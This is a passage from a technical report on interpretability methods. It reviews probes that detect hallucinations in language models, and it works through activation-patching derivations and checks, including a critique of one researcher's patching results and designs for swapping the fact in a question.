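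In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) compared classifiers trained on the writing model's own states with classifiers trained on another model's states. The classifiers detect the first token of each hallucinated stretch of text. On answers written by SmolLM2 1.7B, the AUPRC was 0.47 with Gemma 2 2B's states and 0.36 with SmolLM2's own. Because Gemma is the more capable model, they also tested SmolLM2's states on answers written by the much larger Mistral-7B. The best result was 0.242 with SmolLM2's states and 0.221 with Mistral's, against a chance level of 0.005.

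The evidence that a smaller observer can do better is weak, and it is safer to conclude that the observer did about as well as the writer. The test data contain only 57 such first tokens, and each result comes from one training run. In another of the paper's experiments, replacing the chosen layers with random ones changed the AUPRC from 0.33 to 0.38, more than the 0.021 difference between the two models. SmolLM2 also scored higher with only three of the five classifiers, and all three score the sequence of labels as a whole. Those three gave rare labels extra weight whenever one model processed another's answers, but apparently not when Mistral processed its own.

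Both studies use RAGTruth, where each answer comes with a source passage. A model reading the answer can look for claims that the passage doesn't support, which takes reading ability but little knowledge of the world. Mrykhin and Malykh used trivia questions, which come without a passage. They trained each detector on its own model's answers and then applied it to answers by other models. Detectors generally did best on their own model's answers, which suggests that they had learned something specific to that model. But whichever model wrote the answers, the best detector was usually the one for the largest model, Qwen3 32B.

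Without a passage, a larger model has an advantage because it may know the right answer and may be better at judging which questions the smaller model would find hard. An observer's success therefore shows that a competent reader could find the signal in the text, but not that the signal is only wording. The reader could notice awkward phrasing, compare the answer with a passage, or recall the fact.

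An experimenter can separate some of these possibilities by first asking the observer the same questions. If the probe detects errors only on questions the observer answers correctly, it probably depends on factual knowledge. If it detects errors equally well on questions the observer gets wrong, it more likely depends on wording or difficulty.

The observer can also serve as a baseline for the writer. In the conditional test described earlier, the experimenter trains one classifier on the observer's score and another on that score together with the writer's hidden state. If the second classifier performs better, that is evidence that the writer's states contain something about the error that the observer's probe did not pick up. Otherwise, the writer's probe may show only that the model can judge a text, which is also what a forced-answer experiment tests.

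## Swapping hidden states between the right and wrong runs

Even a probe that works on a model's own answers may detect a signal that has no effect on what the model writes. This happens if the model's later layers don't use the hidden-state direction that the probe reads. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction causally inert if exchanging its value between two inputs hardly changes the output, and calls an inert direction "dead weight" if a probe relies on it heavily.

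*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probing with state replacement in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the states for the objects changed the model's predictions, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the objects' states, but replacing those states no longer changed the predictions.

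Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large fixed set. They ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both from the hidden states flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers. Removing an equal number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

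Tiwari and colleagues had selected the shared features partly for their effect on the output, so those features were bound to have some advantage. The 6% is more informative because it shows that many features with a large weight in the probe have little effect on the answer. In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model did not become more accurate.

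### How activation patching works

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a hidden state by copying it from one run into another. In a forced-answer study, the experimenter runs the question with the right answer and saves the states, then runs it with the wrong answer and replaces one state with the saved one. The later layers continue from the replacement. The usual measure of recovery, which also appears in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), is

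e = (patched − wrong) / (right − wrong)

Each term is the same output score, such as a logit margin, measured in one of the three runs. If the margin is 2 in the right run, −2 in the wrong run and 1 in the patched run, e is 3/4. A value of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged from the wrong run, and 1 means it fully restored the right run's score.

Experimenters can also copy a state from the wrong run into the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying from right to wrong tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from wrong to right tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, neither is necessary, so disrupting one may not change the behaviour.

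Patching can only identify the parts of a model that respond to the difference between the two prompts, which is a serious problem when the prompts differ in the answer token.

### Why copying the whole state always works

The following derivation is this report's own. It assumes that the two runs differ only in their last token (for example, 911 in one and 999 in the other) and that the experimenter reads the score at that position.

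1. As in any matched pair, every state before the answer is the same in both runs, at every layer.
2. The experimenter replaces the whole state at the answer position after some layer with the state from the right run.
3. The next layer computes its new state from the replaced state and the states at earlier positions. All of these now match the right run, so the new state matches it too.
4. The same is true of every later layer, so the patched output equals the output of the right run, and e = 1.

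The argument holds at every layer, even for the vector that enters the first layer, where replacing the vector for 999 with the vector for 911 is the same as typing 911. A graph of e by layer is a flat line at 1, as it would be for two unrelated words. Copying in the opposite direction breaks the behaviour at every layer for the same reason.

Patching only the positions before the answer gives e = 0 because it replaces each state with an identical one. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) likewise describes patching positions before the changed token as pointless.

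The results can differ in four situations:

- **The answer has several tokens.** Suppose both answers end in a full stop and the experimenter patches only that position. At the input the two vectors are identical, so e is 0. After the last layer the patch copies the state that determines the output, so e is 1.
- **The patch is partial.** If the experimenter copies only the output of one attention head or the value along one direction, e can take any value. It can exceed 1 if the parts left unpatched work against the right answer.
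- **The experimenter reads the score at a later position.** Later tokens have already drawn on the answer's states in the layers before the patch. Recovery is 1 for a patch at the input and 0 for a patch after the last layer.
- **The code is faulty.** It may copy the wrong layer or position, or never apply the patch.

A partial patch at the answer position still has a problem with its score. The logit margin was split earlier into a preference p for the right token and a shift s towards the appended one. The two runs differ by 2s because p cancels, so the patch would mainly locate the model's response to the appended token, including any copying.

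### Marín's patching results

Marín copied states from the right run into the wrong run, one layer at a time, and measured how much the right token's score recovered. The table compares his results with what different patches should produce. The spread is the standard deviation across questions.

| Patch or result | Mean e | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Expected: whole last state, one-token answers | 1 at every layer | 0 |
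| Expected: earlier positions only, or no patch applied | 0 at every layer | 0 |
| Expected: last state, long answers with the same final token | 0 at the input, 1 after the last layer | varies |
| Reported: LLaMA-2 13B | about 0 at all depths | about 1 |
| Reported: Mistral 7B, factual questions | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Reported: StableLM-2 1.6B | about 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Marín excludes the StableLM-2 result because he considers the patch invalid. One of his reasons is that a patch at the first layer can't supply the later computation that produces the answer. But the model performs that computation itself after the patch, so correctly patching a one-token answer at the first layer should produce full recovery.

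His other reason is sound. Copying the whole state can't recover more than the full difference, which would score 1, but the average on the control questions was 1.38. The results also varied between questions, which they shouldn't. Marín traces the fault to code that paired the saved states with the wrong layers in StableLM-2, which could explain both problems.

The near-zero results for LLaMA-2 and Mistral also need explaining. Marín treats them as valid and concludes that no single layer restores the right answer, though he adds that this doesn't show the processing is spread over many layers. With one-token answers, e should have been 1. If he appended whole sentences, as his published examples suggest, values near 0 would make sense in the early layers, but recovery should rise towards 1 in the late layers, where LLaMA-2 averaged −0.05.

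If the code had never applied the patch, the average and the spread would both be 0. The reported spread of about 1 means that the patch changed the output on many questions, raising the right token's score on some and lowering it on others.

A sign error could produce this pattern. Suppose the code divided by the absolute value of the gap between the two runs. A perfect patch would then give +1 when the right token's score is higher in the right run and −1 when it is lower. If both cases were equally common, the mean would be 0 and the spread 1, close to the values for LLaMA-2. A mean of 0.32 would give a spread of 0.95, close to the 0.96 Marín reports for Mistral. But the spread of 1.07 for LLaMA-2's control questions is slightly too large for values of +1 and −1. Checking whether this happened would require the code.

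Two quick tests would catch most such faults. The first is to copy a run's states back into the same run, which should change nothing. The second is to patch the last position before the first layer, using one-token answers, which should give e = 1 for every question, apart from rounding errors. Marín has written a corrected version of the patch but has not yet rerun StableLM-2 with it.

The choice of score may have added noise. Marín used only the right token's score, but adding the same amount to every token's score changes that score without changing the model's output. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using the difference between two tokens' scores, which avoids this problem. They also advise checking the two scores separately, because a patch that only damages the model can lower the wrong token's score and look like recovery.

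### Changing one direction

An experimenter can keep most of the information about the answer token by changing the state only along the probe's direction. If w is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the new state in the wrong run is

h′ = h_wrong + [(h_right − h_wrong) · w] w

The expression in square brackets is the difference between the two runs along w. The part of the hidden state at right angles to w stays as it was after 999. The swap only helps if w doesn't represent the token, so the experimenter has to train the probe on balanced answers. The experimenter can use a second probe, trained to recognise the answer token, to check that the changed state still registers as 999.

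As a control, the experimenter should add random vectors of the same length as the change along w. Applying the formula to random directions would make very small changes, because in a state with 5,120 numbers, the component along a random direction is typically only about 1.4% as long as the full difference between two runs. The probe's direction would then look special merely because its change was larger.

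In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on forced answers from 200 TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions. They then added the probe's direction to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B-Instruct at layer 20 while the model wrote its own answers to the other 617 questions. The error rate was 56% without the intervention. It rose to 61% with a strong push towards "wrong" and fell to 52% with a strong push towards "right", a total change of 9.1 percentage points before rounding. A random direction changed the error rate by 0.8 points, and a direction at right angles to the probe's changed it by 0.3. Across six models, the effect of the learned direction ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

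This is better evidence than probe accuracy that the model uses what the probe detects, and it concerns answers the model wrote itself. But the controls are weaker than they look, because the two are nearly the same test. The second control direction is the part of a random vector orthogonal to w, and in thousands of dimensions a random vector is already almost entirely orthogonal to w. A direction for some other property, such as caution, would be a stricter control.

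Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the reference list of correct answers than with the list of incorrect ones, so a direction that changes the model's style could improve this score without making the answers more accurate.

They also erased the direction from the states, and probe accuracy fell to chance in all five models tested. This shows that the probes relied on the direction, but not whether the model used it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues that checks this by measuring how the model's performance changes after the removal.

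Other attempts have had mixed results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested seven ways of finding a direction for correct answers, and none consistently improved the model's success on new questions. In a very small test of 12 tasks, one of them did no better than a random direction of the same size. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, most directions specific to one kind of truthfulness strengthened the model's preference for correct answers over false ones of the same type, such as the right person's name over another's. The general truth direction weakened that preference, though a general direction may be adequate for detecting falsehoods.

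A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, lists several reasons a patch can mislead. The model may have a second route to the same result, the copied value may not fit its new context, or the behaviour may depend on several directions together.

### Changing the fact in the question

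An experimenter can remove the difference in answer tokens by using the same answer in both runs and changing the fact that makes it right. For example, one run could be "In the US, dial: 911. Is this correct?" and the other "In the UK, dial: 911. Is this correct?" The score is the margin between "YES" and "NO" at the end of the text. Copying 911 can't explain a difference between the runs, because 911 appears in both.

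The effect of a patch now depends on its position and layer:

| Position patched | At the input | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| "US" or "UK" | e = 1 | e = 0 |
| 911 | e = 0 | e = 0 |
| End of the text | e = 0 | e = 1 |

The zeros and ones follow from the same reasoning as before, but the layers in between are informative. If e rises above zero at 911 in the middle layers, the state there contains information about the country that affects the model's verdict. That information might be a judgment that 911 is wrong for the UK, or only the country's name being passed along to the end of the text. Either way, the model would be using information at the position where a forced-answer probe reads its state.

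Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the words that carry the fact, but without a forced answer. They used 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and measured whether GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, returned to the first prompt's answer. At the last token of the landmark's name, they copied only the output of the MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes every position separately, in five neighbouring layers at a time. Because the patch was partial, full recovery was not guaranteed.

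The result depended heavily on how the second run was created. Adding random noise to the landmark's name produced a clear peak in recovery around layer 16, which fits an earlier theory that these layers retrieve facts. The peak was much less visible when the name was replaced with that of another real landmark. Across different numbers of layers patched together, peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

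Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend replacing words with similar ones instead. In a forced-answer study, researchers can do this by replacing "US" with "UK" and keeping the rest of the prompt the same.
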